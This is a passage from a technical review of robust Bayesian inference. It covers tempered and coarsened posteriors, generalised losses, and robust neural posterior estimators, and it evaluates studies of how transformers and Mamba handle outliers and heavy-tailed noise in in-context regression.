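Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss also measures how many bits it takes to encode the data, and the average needs fewer bits than the best hypothesis. This would almost never happen with a correct model. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the ratio of the averaged probability to the probability under that hypothesis would have an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the average's log loss would then be lower than that hypothesis's by K or more with a probability of at most e^(−K). In one run of the main experiment, the gap exceeded 30 after about 90 points, which should happen less than once in ten trillion runs if the model is correct. The damage appears in the squared error while the log loss is unusually good, so training a network only to lower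 log loss does not directly discourage it.

### A learning rate below one

Grünwald and van Ommen repair the regression by tempering the likelihood:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · [p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)]^η.

They call η the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. A value between 0 and 1 gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, which keeps the posterior closer to the prior. For a regression with a fixed set of inputs, a smaller η has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as a prior that pulls them more strongly towards its centre.

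There is also a deeper reason why this works. Let p* be the true distribution and θ̃ the closest hypothesis, and replace each hypothesis θ with

p*(x, y) · [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ̃)]^η.

At θ = θ̃ the ratio is 1, so the new set of hypotheses contains the truth. In the regression, if η is small enough, none of these functions integrates to more than 1. If one integrates to less, we can assign the missing probability to an outcome that never occurs. Applying Bayes' rule to this set gives exactly the tempered posterior, because p* and the denominator are the same for every θ and cancel. The tempered posterior is therefore an ordinary posterior for a correct model, so the usual convergence theorems apply, although convergence takes roughly 1/η times as much data.

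The right η depends on the unknown truth. Choosing it by the usual Bayesian criterion fails, because that criterion rewards the averaged forecast and so favours values near 1. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm instead goes through the data in order and picks the η that minimises

Σᵢ E_θ[−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

where θ comes from the tempered posterior given the earlier points. The usual criterion averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. SafeBayes takes the logarithm first, so it scores hypotheses one at a time, and no single hypothesis can imitate noise that varies with x.

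SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 for the polynomial example and fitted the curve well. In the main experiment it did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. It needed about twice as many points with the wrong model as with the correct one, as expected when half the points carry little information. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing the learning rate by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from the others. This worked with squared error but failed badly with log loss. They acknowledge in their supplementary material that neither SafeBayes nor tempering can handle some kinds of misspecification.

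### A limit on the effective sample size

A fixed η slows overconfidence but doesn't prevent it, because ηn still grows without limit. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, make the power shrink as data accumulate. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. They then condition on the two datasets having similar distributions, within a relative entropy of R, rather than on the datasets being equal. The tolerance R has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

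The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with power α/(α + n). Sampling variation contributes a variance proportional to 1/n, and the tolerance adds one proportional to 1/α. The sum of the two corresponds to an effective sample size of

1 / (1/n + 1/α) = nα/(α + n),

which is close to n when n is small but never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson use this to test whether a coin is fair. They put half the prior probability on a bias of exactly 1/2 and spread the other half evenly over all biases. They set α = 1/(2 · 0.02²) = 1,250 to tolerate a corruption that shifts the proportion of heads by about 0.02. Suppose slight corruption makes a fair coin's record show 51% heads after 100,000 flips. The probability that the coin is fair is then about one in two million under Bayes' rule and about 96% under the coarsened rule. If the record showed 56% heads, well beyond the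 tolerance, the coarsened probability would fall to about 0.4%.

They also fitted mixtures of normal distributions to data from two skewed groups. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior kept adding components to fit the skewed shapes, while the coarsened posterior settled on two. The main drawback of the coarsened posterior is that it stays uncertain even if the data are cleaner than expected.

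### Losses that limit each point

Tempering and coarsening weaken all evidence alike. General Bayesian updating can treat each point differently, because it replaces the negative log likelihood with any suitable loss ℓ:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−w · Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ)).

As Jewson explains, this posterior is the distribution that minimises w times the expected total loss plus the relative entropy between the distribution and the prior. With ℓ = −log p, setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a smaller w gives tempering. The loss need not come from a probability distribution, so it can be Tukey's biweight.

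Other losses come from replacing relative entropy with a different measure of distance between distributions. The β-divergence leads to

ℓ(y, θ) = −p(y | θ)^β / β + (1/(1 + β)) · ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+β) dz.

For normal noise with a fixed standard deviation, the integral doesn't depend on θ. Differentiating the first term gives the ordinary pull multiplied by p(y | θ)^β, so a point counts for less when it is improbable under the hypothesis. If the standard deviation is 1 and the weights are scaled so that a perfect fit has weight 1, a point with residual r has pull r · exp(−βr²/2). At β = 1/4 the pull peaks at r = 2, as it does for Student-t noise with ν = 4, but then falls much faster. The related γ-divergence gives the same weights in this example.

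Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, use a loss based on the slope of the log density:

ℓ(y, θ) = w(y)² · [∂ log p(y | θ)/∂y]² + 2 · ∂/∂y [w(y)² · ∂ log p(y | θ)/∂y].

Here w(y) is a weight that the user makes small for extreme values. It depends on the measurement but not on θ, so with normal noise and a normal prior the posterior stays normal. Bharti and colleagues prove that their method is robust to outliers and point out that tempering has no such guarantee.

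These methods need a way to choose the scale of the loss, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes the width of the posterior but not which θ minimises the loss. Some researchers choose the scale so that intervals have the right coverage in repeated samples, and others match it to a bootstrap, which resamples the data. Jewson (2026) reviews these methods and calls the field new and fast-moving. The choice of distance also has practical limits. For example, total variation changes by at most 0.01 when 1% of the data change, but using it requires estimating the data's density, which is impractical in more than a few dimensions.

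### The repairs on ten measurements

The table shows the results of applying these rules to nine measurements at 0 and a tenth that varies, with the same normal prior as before. The biweight has a threshold of 4.685, a standard choice, and the β-divergence uses β = 1/4. The slope-based loss uses w(y)² = 1/(1 + y²/4) and is scaled to match Bayes' rule when all weights are 1. The last column gives the posterior standard deviation when the tenth measurement is 20.

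| Rule | Mean, tenth at 2 | Mean, tenth at 20 | Mean, tenth at 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, normal noise | 0.18 | 1.82 | 9.09 | 0.30 |
| Tempering, power 1/2 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 0.41 |
| Coarsening, α = 1/2 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 3.23 | 0.82 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| β-divergence | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Weighted slope of log density | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.32 |

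Tempering with power 1/2 hardly moves the estimate. It halves the precision of all ten measurements, including the outlier, so only the prior gains relative weight. With a flat prior, the estimate would stay at 2 for any power above zero. The influence curve is still a straight line, with a slope of 1/12 instead of 1/11. Coarsening with α = 10 gives the same result for ten measurements, because the power is again 1/2. After a thousand measurements, with one in ten at 20, the coarsened posterior would have a mean of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with a standard deviation of 0.03 under Bayes' rule. Coarsening would therefore prevent the extreme confidence but leave the estimate far from 0.

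Miller and Dunson's way of setting the tolerance gives a much smaller α here. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart have a relative entropy of 2, so tolerating a shift that large requires α = 1/2. The posterior then has mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.82, so 0 becomes a plausible value, but the ten measurements together count for less than half of one ordinary measurement.

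The last three rules bring the estimate to 0.02 or less and keep nearly all the precision of the good data, which alone would also give a posterior standard deviation of 0.32. Their main weakness is that the user needs some idea of where the good data lie. The slope-based loss above centres its weights on 0, for instance, and a user who centred them on 20 would discard the nine good measurements.

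### How to recognise each rule in a network

The test for heavy tails, which changes one output and tracks the centre of the forecast, can also show whether a network is too confident overall or gives too much weight to extreme outputs. If the centre keeps moving in proportion to that output, tempering might describe the network but a point-weighting rule does not. If the centre moves back as the output becomes more extreme, some form of point-weighting is more likely.

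A different experiment adds clean examples and measures how quickly the network becomes confident. In the normal model, uncertainty about θ shrinks roughly as 1/√n under Bayes' rule and as 1/√(ηn) under tempering, while under coarsening it eventually stops shrinking. A point-weighting rule gives almost the same confidence as Bayes' rule on clean data. A network can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary prompts and still differ greatly from Bayes' rule when a prompt contains an outlier.

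With normal noise, tempering with a power of 1/2 gives exactly the same posterior for θ as doubling the noise variance, so we can't tell the two apart from the estimate alone. Their forecasts differ because tempering leaves the assumed noise in the next measurement unchanged. After the ten measurements, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.08 under tempering and 1.47 with the doubled variance.

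When the outputs are labels, we compare the odds between tasks instead of computing an estimate. Suppose nine of ten labels are right. One hypothesis follows the task and gives a wrong label a probability of one in a million, while the other picks between two labels at random. Under Bayes' rule with equal priors, the random hypothesis leads by about 977 to 1. Tempering with power 1/2 reduces the lead to 31 to 1, and no power above zero can reverse it. But if the loss on each example is capped at 4, the total loss is about 4 for the task hypothesis and 6.9 for the random one, so the task hypothesis leads by about 19 to 1.

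Grünwald and van Ommen's regression suggests a test that uses no wrong examples. One could add many exact outputs at a single input and check whether the network's forecasts at other inputs get worse. If they do, the cause cannot be that the network gives extreme examples too much weight, since none of the added examples is extreme.

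## Neural estimators trained with and without contaminated data

An influence curve measured on a network is easiest to interpret when we know the exact Bayesian answer, as we do for the mean of a normal distribution. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) began with this case when they tested amortised inference in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*. They work on models of human decision-making, where a few careless responses can distort the results.

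### A network that learned the exact formula

To simulate each dataset, a program draws a mean μ from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws 10 to 100 measurements with that mean and a standard deviation of 1. One network compresses the measurements into two numbers, and another turns those numbers into a posterior distribution for μ. Training adjusts both networks to give more probability to the μ that the program drew. After 1.28 million simulated datasets, the networks' posterior mean agreed almost perfectly with the exact one on new data of the same kind.

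To measure the influence curve, Wu and colleagues built idealised samples from evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution, so that the result wouldn't depend on the luck of one draw. They added one contaminant c, between −100 and 100, and recorded the change in the posterior mean. If S is the sum of the n original measurements, the exact change is

(S + c)/(n + 2) − S/(n + 1).

This is linear in c, with slope 1/(n + 2). With 20 measurements, a contaminant at 100 moves the estimate by about 4.5. The network's curves matched the exact lines for samples of 10, 20 and 100. When Wu and colleagues replaced a growing share of each sample with copies of −100, the average estimate fell in proportion to that share, as the formula predicts. The network is therefore as vulnerable to a single bad measurement as the exact posterior is.

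Training alone did not guarantee this match. Measurements have a standard deviation of about 1.4 across the whole prior, and the most extreme of the roughly 70 million in the training data was probably near 8. The training loss therefore did not depend on how the network responded to a contaminant at 100, but the network still gave the response that normal noise implies. This is probably because the exact posterior mean depends only on the sum and number of the measurements, and a network that has learned to add can keep adding outside its training range.

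### Adding gross errors to the simulator

Wu and colleagues then gave each simulated measurement a 10% chance of coming from a Student-t distribution centred on μ. They trained three new networks, one each for distributions with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, and kept the other settings the same. The target was still the true μ, so a network could lower its loss by discounting misleading measurements.

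When the Student-t has 1 degree of freedom, making it a Cauchy distribution, the influence curve rises almost linearly near zero, then turns back toward zero and stays close to it out to ±100. Wu and colleagues found that this curve largely overlaps with the one for Tukey's biweight with a threshold of 6, even though they did not use the biweight in training.

The exact posterior for the new simulator accounts for the resemblance. Let p(r) be the probability that a measurement with residual r came from the Cauchy distribution. The pull of that measurement is then

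pull = (1 − p(r)) · r + p(r) · 2r/(1 + r²).

The probability p(r) rises from 12% at a residual of 2 to 44% at 3 and 94% at 4, so the pull peaks at about 2.1 near a residual of 2.6 and falls to 0.7 at 4 and 0.02 at 100. The biweight's pull, r(1 − r²/36)², peaks near 2.7 and is exactly zero beyond 6. The Bayesian pull is still 0.3 at 6, but with 20 good measurements this moves the estimate by less than 0.02, a shift that would be hard to see on a plot.

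With 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the networks also discounted moderate outliers, but their influence curves rose again at the extremes and varied much more between samples. Exact Bayesian inference with the same assumptions would not produce this rise. Even with 5 degrees of freedom, a measurement at 100 has a pull of only 0.06 and would move the estimate by about 0.003.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to extrapolation, since the training data contained no such values. The table gives their figures for far outliers, here values more than about 4.7 to 4.9 from the mean. The next column is calculated from the length of training, assuming that every simulated dataset was new.

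| Training data | Far outliers | Expected number of measurements more than 50 from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0002% | 0 |
| 10% Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | 1.27% | about 90,000 |
| 10% Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.17% | about 120 |
| 10% Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.05% | less than 1 |

The network trained with 5 degrees of freedom was probably never trained on a measurement beyond 50. For the one trained with 3 degrees of freedom, such a value occurred in about one dataset in 10,000, so a poor response there added almost nothing to its average loss. An explicit Student-t likelihood determines the influence of a measurement at 100 even if none ever occurs, but a network has to learn that influence from its training data, so it can learn heavy tails only as far out as those data reach. Protecting against very rare errors may therefore require making them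 more common in training than in reality, which also changes the error rate that the network assumes.

The contamination rate used in training matters in a similar way. For the breakdown test, Wu and colleagues set the true mean to 3 so that an estimator that fell back on the prior mean of 0 would not look correct. They again replaced measurements with copies of −100. Among the networks trained with Cauchy errors, those trained at contamination rates of 5%, 10% or 20% did not break down, but the one trained at 1% broke down when about 40% of the data were bad. An exact Bayesian who assumed a 1% rate would not have broken down at that level, so a lack of training cases is again a likely cause. Eight contaminants among 20 measurements occur about once in 2,800 datasets at a rate of 10%, but once in 90 billion at 1%.

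When every measurement was −100, the estimates returned to 0. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the network no longer extracted information from the data. An estimate of 0 is also close to the correct Bayesian answer. Under the normal prior, a mean of −100 is far less probable than 20 gross errors, and the exact posterior for 20 measurements would peak at about −0.4.

On clean data, the three robust networks were about as accurate as the standard network but less confident, which makes sense because they were trained to allow for bad data. Across 20,000 clean datasets of 20 measurements, their average errors were within 0.2% of the standard network's, while their posterior variances were larger by about 10%, 6% and 3% for 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. Wu and colleagues compare their estimate of a 9% loss for the Cauchy network with a published loss of 11.2% for Tukey's biweight. The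 comparison is rough because the biweight's figure describes how much its estimates vary between samples, while the Cauchy network's figure describes the uncertainty it reports.

### Reaction times

The main application is the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how long people take to choose between two answers. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is the average speed of accumulation, and the boundary separation reflects how much evidence the person requires. The non-decision time covers perceiving the stimulus and making the response. It must be shorter than the fastest response, so one accidental early key press can distort its estimate.

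Wu and colleagues trained a larger network on clean simulations of this model, then added one false response to 200 good ones. False responses under a second lowered the estimated non-decision time and raised the boundary separation. Longer false responses had less effect on non-decision time but still changed other estimates, especially the drift rate. In the breakdown test, a single false response was enough to severely distort the estimates.

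With several false responses of 0.01 seconds, the estimated posterior mean of the non-decision time became negative. The prior allows only positive times, so no Bayesian posterior could have a negative mean. In *BayesFlow 2*, Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the software that Wu and colleagues used, and warn that networks can fail in this way on data unlike their training data. A conventional sampler that converges still returns the posterior of the assumed model on such data. Wu and colleagues compared a simpler version of their network with a conventional sampler only on clean data, so we can't tell how much of the sensitivity to one false response is correct Bayesian behaviour.

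They then trained four robust networks by replacing about 10% of the simulated trials with a random choice and a false reaction time. One network's false times came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20 seconds. The other three used the absolute value of a Student-t variable with 1 (the Cauchy distribution), 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. All four networks resisted single outliers much better than the standard one. The Cauchy version worked best overall. In one of the two experimental conditions, it tolerated about 25% false responses, whether their reaction times were 0.01 or 20 seconds.

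The uniform version tolerated the largest share of 20-second responses but broke down earlier on very short ones. Only 5% of the false response times in its training data were under a second, compared with half for the Cauchy version. The uniform version also remained robust to outliers between 20 and 25 seconds, which its training data never included, but this is a much shorter extrapolation than the one on which the networks with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom failed in the normal example.

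The loss of precision was much larger than for the normal mean. The table shows its range over the model's five parameters on 10,000 clean datasets. A 43% loss means that the standard network's posterior variance was 57% of the robust network's.

| False reaction times | Loss of accuracy | Loss of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 1 degree of freedom | 12–24% | 27–43% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 14–28% | 31–43% |
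| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 14–27% | 29–43% |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 seconds | 6–15% | 24–36% |

Wu and colleagues point to the model's complexity and the dependence between its parameters. Overlap between real and false responses probably contributes too. A measurement at 20 stands out in a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0, but a random guess after 0.6 seconds looks like a real response, so a robust network must also discount some real data. The uniform version lost the least performance, which fits this explanation, because most of its false times were far too long to be mistaken for real ones.

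A higher contamination rate in training also reduced precision. For non-decision time, the loss grew from 14% at a rate of 1% to 51% at a rate of 20%. Accuracy, however, was best at 20%. Wu and colleagues recommend a rate between 5% and 10%.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which three people judged whether images were bright or dark. When people try to respond quickly, they usually need less evidence, so the boundary separation should fall. The robust network's estimates showed this pattern in the raw data and barely changed after the usual removal of responses under 200 or over 2,500 milliseconds. The standard network's estimates of boundary separation did not show the pattern in the raw data, because very fast responses had inflated them.

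### Bounded influence in the updating rule

Contaminated training gives no guarantee about errors that the simulator did not produce. Bharti and colleagues instead put the protection into the updating rule. They train a network on clean simulations to approximate the density of the data for any parameter value. To update the prior, they then use the weighted loss based on the slope of the log density, which appeared among the repairs above. The weight of an observation x is

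w(x) = (1 + d(x)²)^(−1/ζ),

where d(x) is its distance from a robust estimate of the data's centre, in units of a robust estimate of their spread. A smaller ζ makes the weight fall faster.

The main theorem shows that when a tiny share ε of the data moves to an arbitrary point, the posterior density changes at a limited rate as ε increases from zero, no matter where the point is. With ordinary Bayesian updating and a thin-tailed density, such as a normal, the rate has no limit. The theorem requires the prior's tails to be light enough and the weight to fall fast enough to offset any growth in the slope and curvature of the network's log density at extreme values. For networks that output a mixture of normal distributions with variances between fixed limits, any ζ up to 2 works. Masked autoregressive flows, which build a density by repeatedly shifting and rescaling a normal variable, need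 a ζ of at most 1.

The theorem bounds the influence curve but does not give a breakdown point, so it doesn't show what happens when, for example, 30% of the data are bad. The proof also treats the centre and spread in the weight as fixed, although in practice both are estimated from the same contaminated data. Estimating them robustly should limit the problem, but the guarantee then depends partly on those estimates.

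Bharti and colleagues tested the method on a flexible four-parameter distribution, with 100 observations of which about 10% were shifted down by 50. The 95% credible region contained the true parameters in all 20 runs with the robust method and in none with the ordinary neural method. The robust method took 163 seconds per dataset and the ordinary one 36, mainly because the robust method computes second derivatives and calibrates the scale of its loss. A restricted version took about 5 seconds. It requires a normal prior and a network whose log density is linear in the parameters, apart from the normalising constant. The comparison did not include training on contaminated data, so we can't tell from it which approach works better on the same problem.

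Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, leave both the trained network and the updating rule unchanged and instead alter the summary of the data that the network receives. They search for the summary whose typical data best match the observed data, using a distance that a few outliers can affect only slightly. They adjust the summary only when the original fits the data poorly. The method is useful when retraining takes a lot of computation, but it still relies on simulations to learn what data go with each summary.

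### Why these methods do not transfer directly to language models

All of these methods start from a simulator. Wu and colleagues could choose a 10% error rate and a Cauchy distribution because they wrote the program that generated the data. Nobody has written such a program for web text, so researchers can't look up how often a list of examples contains a wrong answer, or change that rate and retrain with everything else the same. For the same reason, they have no exact posterior to compare with a language model's answer.

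In the simulations, the training target was the true μ even when some measurements were bad, so discounting the bad ones lowered the loss. A language model trained on web text instead predicts what comes next, which may repeat an earlier mistake, so discounting the mistake could make its predictions worse. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas a writer who gets one answer wrong may be more likely to get others wrong. If so, a language model might predict text better by giving a single wrong example more weight than an independent error would warrant.

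The networks above could discount a measurement of 100 because it was far from the others, but a wrong label in a prompt, such as a wrong nationality, looks like any other label. Bharti and colleagues' method uses the slope of a density, which requires continuous data, so it cannot handle such labels without modification.

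## Transformers trained on regression problems with light and heavy noise

A small transformer trained from scratch resembles a language model more closely than the estimators above do, and researchers can still control the tasks and the noise. It reads examples in sequence, as in a prompt, and predicts the next output. Most later work follows the version that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) built in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*

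For each training prompt, a program draws 20 weights w from a standard normal distribution. It also draws inputs, each a list x of 20 standard normal numbers, and computes each output y = w · x by multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results. The transformer, which is similar to GPT-2 and has 9.5 million parameters, receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. It predicts each output from the current input and the pairs before it, and training lowers the squared error of these predictions. Training covers 32 million prompts. To speed up learning, it starts with prompts of 5 active dimensions and 11 pairs and builds up to 20 dimensions and 41 pairs.

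Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so that always answering 0 gives an error of about 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, just enough to determine the weights, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorization can't explain errors this low, because even the best match among 32 million memorized weight vectors would leave an error of about 0.2.

### Why the Bayesian answer is ridge regression

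Training on squared error pushes the network towards the posterior mean. Let c be the examples and the query. The expected squared error of a prediction q is

E[(y − q)² | c] = Var(y | c) + (q − E[y | c])².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the posterior mean of y. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a large enough transformer with enough training data comes arbitrarily close to this mean if the functions are bounded and the noise averages zero. It also proves a form of robustness to changes in the distribution of tasks, but this result doesn't cover wrong examples. Squared error doesn't train the network to predict the width of the forecast, but an influence curve requires only the centre.

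Now add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the outputs. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, minus the log posterior of w is

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + σ² |w|².

The first term is the usual least-squares criterion and the second penalises large weights. Minimising the sum is called ridge regression. The posterior is normal, so its mean lies at the minimum:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters most near 20 examples, where least squares can fit the noise with huge weights. With σ = 1 and 20 examples, least squares has an infinite expected error, while that of ridge regression is about 0.2 on Garg and colleagues' scale. With 40 examples the two are close, at 0.053 and 0.046.

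Ridge regression is not robust to outliers. Its prediction is linear in y, so changing one output by c moves the prediction in proportion to c, as it did for the mean of ten measurements. The penalty usually makes the influence curve less steep, but the curve is still a straight line.

Garg and colleagues trained their network without noise, then tested it on outputs with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Its error closely followed that of least squares away from 20 examples and peaked near 20, as is typical of least squares. They point out that the network could not have learned the right penalty from noiseless training.

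Training without noise does not define the right answer for more than 20 noisy examples, because no weights fit them all exactly and every hypothesis gives the data a probability of zero. Least squares is the limit of ridge regression as σ shrinks to zero, but other assumptions about errors lead to other limits. For example, if errors are rare and large, the limit is the set of weights that fits the most examples exactly. The network predicted roughly as if errors were normally distributed, although nothing in its training required this.

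### An early claim of resilience

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested transformers of the same design on six types of noise in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, and concluded that the transformers are notably resilient. The researchers added noise only to the examples and compared each prediction with the clean output. The table gives their estimates of how much noise the transformers tolerate before they perform noticeably worse than without noise.

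| Noise in the examples | Tolerated σ |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.10 |
| Normal | 0.45 |
| Poisson | 0.43 |
| Exponential | 0.39 |
| Multiplicative | 0.23 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.22 |

These amounts are modest: the tolerated normal noise is a tenth of the outputs' standard deviation, which is about 4.5. Multiplicative noise is on a different scale because it changes each output by a proportion of its value. Salt-and-pepper noise is the most like a prompt with occasional errors, because it shifts a few outputs by a fixed amount. Cheng and colleagues define its σ as √(2p), where p is the share of shifted outputs, so a tolerance of 0.22 corresponds to errors in one output in 40. They also report that under multiplicative and salt-and-pepper noise, the transformer did worse than their simple baselines and worse than always answering 0.

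In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 outliers of size 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 in otherwise clean prompts. The results seem more favourable to the transformer, which was more stable than the baselines, with a lead that grew with the size of the outliers. But the baselines were least squares, an average over the nearest examples, and an estimate of w from the average of yᵢxᵢ, all of which are linear in the outputs, so an outlier has unlimited influence on them. With one outlier of size c among 40 examples, the expected error of least squares is c²/760. When c is 100, this is about 13, which is 13 times the error of always answering 0.

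The transformer's design may explain much of its lead. GPT-2 rescales its internal vectors to a standard size before each layer and again before the final answer, so the answer stays within some fixed limit for any prompt, whatever the network has learned about errors. L1 regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares, would be a fairer comparison. With 39 clean examples and one outlier, it would almost always recover the weights exactly. The experiments therefore support the claim that the transformer is resilient to small noise, but they don't show that it detects outliers.

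Cheng and colleagues also trained networks with normal noise, with σ between 0.2 and 1. Training noise made little difference when the test noise was below about 0.5, but above that the networks trained with more noise did clearly better. The smallest network, with three layers, also made worse predictions on clean prompts when trained with more noise. A network performing ridge regression would show the same gain on noisy prompts, because training with noise would teach it a larger penalty. It would not be expected to resist gross errors, but this experiment did not test for that because the test noise was always normal.

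### Training on heavy-tailed noise

The test bed can be more informative when the training noise has heavy tails. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five types of noise and tested each network on the type it had trained on. One type was Student-t noise with 2 degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance. About one in 10,000 of its errors is larger than 100. If the prompts had 41 examples, as in the original test bed, full training would include more than 100,000 errors of that size, giving the network many chances to learn how to treat them.

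With this noise, least squares and ridge regression did not improve as the number of examples grew. The transformer improved and was clearly the best method, while one version of L1 regression improved less. Cao and colleagues argue that no classical estimator tied to a fixed likelihood can explain the transformer's advantage, but they did not try the obvious candidate, a Bayesian who assumes Student-t noise. Student-t noise gives no simple formula for the best weights, but one can compute the posterior mean by sampling. Very distant examples would barely affect this Bayesian's estimate.

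None of the baselines combines this likelihood with the right prior. Ridge regression uses the prior over weights but assumes normal noise. L1 regression uses no prior, and although it limits each example's influence on the fit, an outlier's influence stays constant however distant it is. Cao and colleagues ran L1 regression with two solvers that minimise the same sum of absolute residuals, but only one improved with more examples. When there are more examples than weights, the two should normally agree, so at least one probably stopped before reaching the minimum.

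With 3 degrees of freedom, the variance is finite and the transformer's advantage disappeared. Cao and colleagues see a sharp transition between the two cases, but theory suggests a more gradual change. At 3 degrees of freedom, the best estimator still needs only half as many examples as least squares when data is plentiful. The gain is probably smaller in these prompts, which have only about twice as many examples as weights, so it might not be visible. The network for 3 degrees of freedom was also trained for 200,000 steps instead of 500,000, which could have hidden an advantage.

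The test outputs appear to be noisy too. Cao and colleagues' formula compares each prediction with yₖ₊₁, which includes the noise, and they use the same loss in training and evaluation. For Student-t noise with 2 degrees of freedom, even a perfect prediction of w · x would then have an average absolute error of 1.41, and every method would have an infinite average squared error. The choice of loss therefore matters, but their descriptions of it conflict. A figure caption specifies absolute error for training and evaluation, while the appendix and conclusion describe training on squared error.

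Noisy test outputs could explain some of the transformer's advantage with the other types of noise. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise are never negative, so they raise the average output. A transformer can learn to add this average to its predictions, but the baselines can't because they predict ŵ · x with no constant term. If this is the reason, the transformer's lead should grow with the average of the noise. With gamma noise, the lead was mild when the average was 1 and larger when it was 3 or 4. With Poisson noise, there was almost no lead at an average of 0.5, but it grew at 2 and 3. The results for exponential noise fit this explanation less well, because the transformer only matched the strongest baselines in the follow-up tests, even when the noise averaged 2. Bernoulli noise never averaged more than 0.4, which is too little to test this. The explanation doesn't apply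 to Student-t noise, which is symmetric around zero.

Cao and colleagues are also wrong to call L1 regression optimal for exponential noise. Exponential noise can only raise an output, so any weights that predict more than an observed output have zero likelihood. The best fit must therefore stay at or below every output, but L1 regression does not impose this constraint.

The Student-t result remains good evidence that training on heavy-tailed noise makes a transformer much less sensitive to it. But each network trained on only one type of noise, so the result can't confirm Cao and colleagues' suggestion that the network infers the type from the prompt. The average error also doesn't show the shape of the influence curve. Finding that would require changing one output in a prompt by larger and larger amounts and checking whether the prediction eventually moves back, as Wu and colleagues did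 for their estimators.

### Heavy tails in the tasks instead

In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) put the heavy tails in the distribution of the regression weights. Their tasks have 8 weights and up to 64 examples, and the noise is always normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. They drew the training weights from Student-t distributions with 3, 5 or 10 degrees of freedom, or from a normal distribution, all with the same variance. They then tested the networks on weights centred away from zero.

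When every training prompt had new weights, the lightest tails gave the best predictions for small shifts and the heaviest tails for large ones. A normal distribution with a larger variance made predictions worse when there was no shift and did not improve them when there was one.

Azizian and Hasan explain the benefit with a bound on how far an ideal Bayesian's beliefs are from the true task θ* after T examples. The part that depends on the prior π is proportional to

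log(1/π(θ*)) / T.

For a single weight of 10, log(1/π) is about 51 under a standard normal prior but 9.7 under a Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance. The Bayesian with the Student-t prior therefore needs about a fifth as many examples to make this term equally small.

Heavy tails have a drawback when training reuses a limited set of tasks. Azizian and Hasan prove a second bound, on the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. This bound becomes worse as the tails grow heavier. In their regression experiments, the advantage of heavy tails at large shifts disappeared when there were few training tasks. A small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution contains few extreme tasks, so the network can learn little about them. How much heavy tails hurt performance depends on the problem. On random paths that drift back towards an average, they do little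 harm even without a shift.

These networks become more adaptable but not more resistant to errors. As with the single measurement at 20, a heavy-tailed prior lets one extreme output move the estimate further. This helps if the task is unusual but hurts if the output is an error.

### Outliers that carry a marker

A network can also discount bad examples based on something in their inputs. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for yes-or-no classification. Each input contains a pattern that determines its label, plus an irrelevant pattern. Some examples also contain an outlier pattern, and in training their labels are random. Li and colleagues compare this to inserting the phrase "James Bond" into film reviews and giving those reviews unreliable labels.

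They analyse a one-layer version of Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence step by step and can reduce the weight of earlier material. Its output adds up the labels, each multiplied by a measure of similarity between the example and the query and by a gate

Gᵢ = gᵢ · (1 − gᵢ₊₁) · (1 − gᵢ₊₂) · …,

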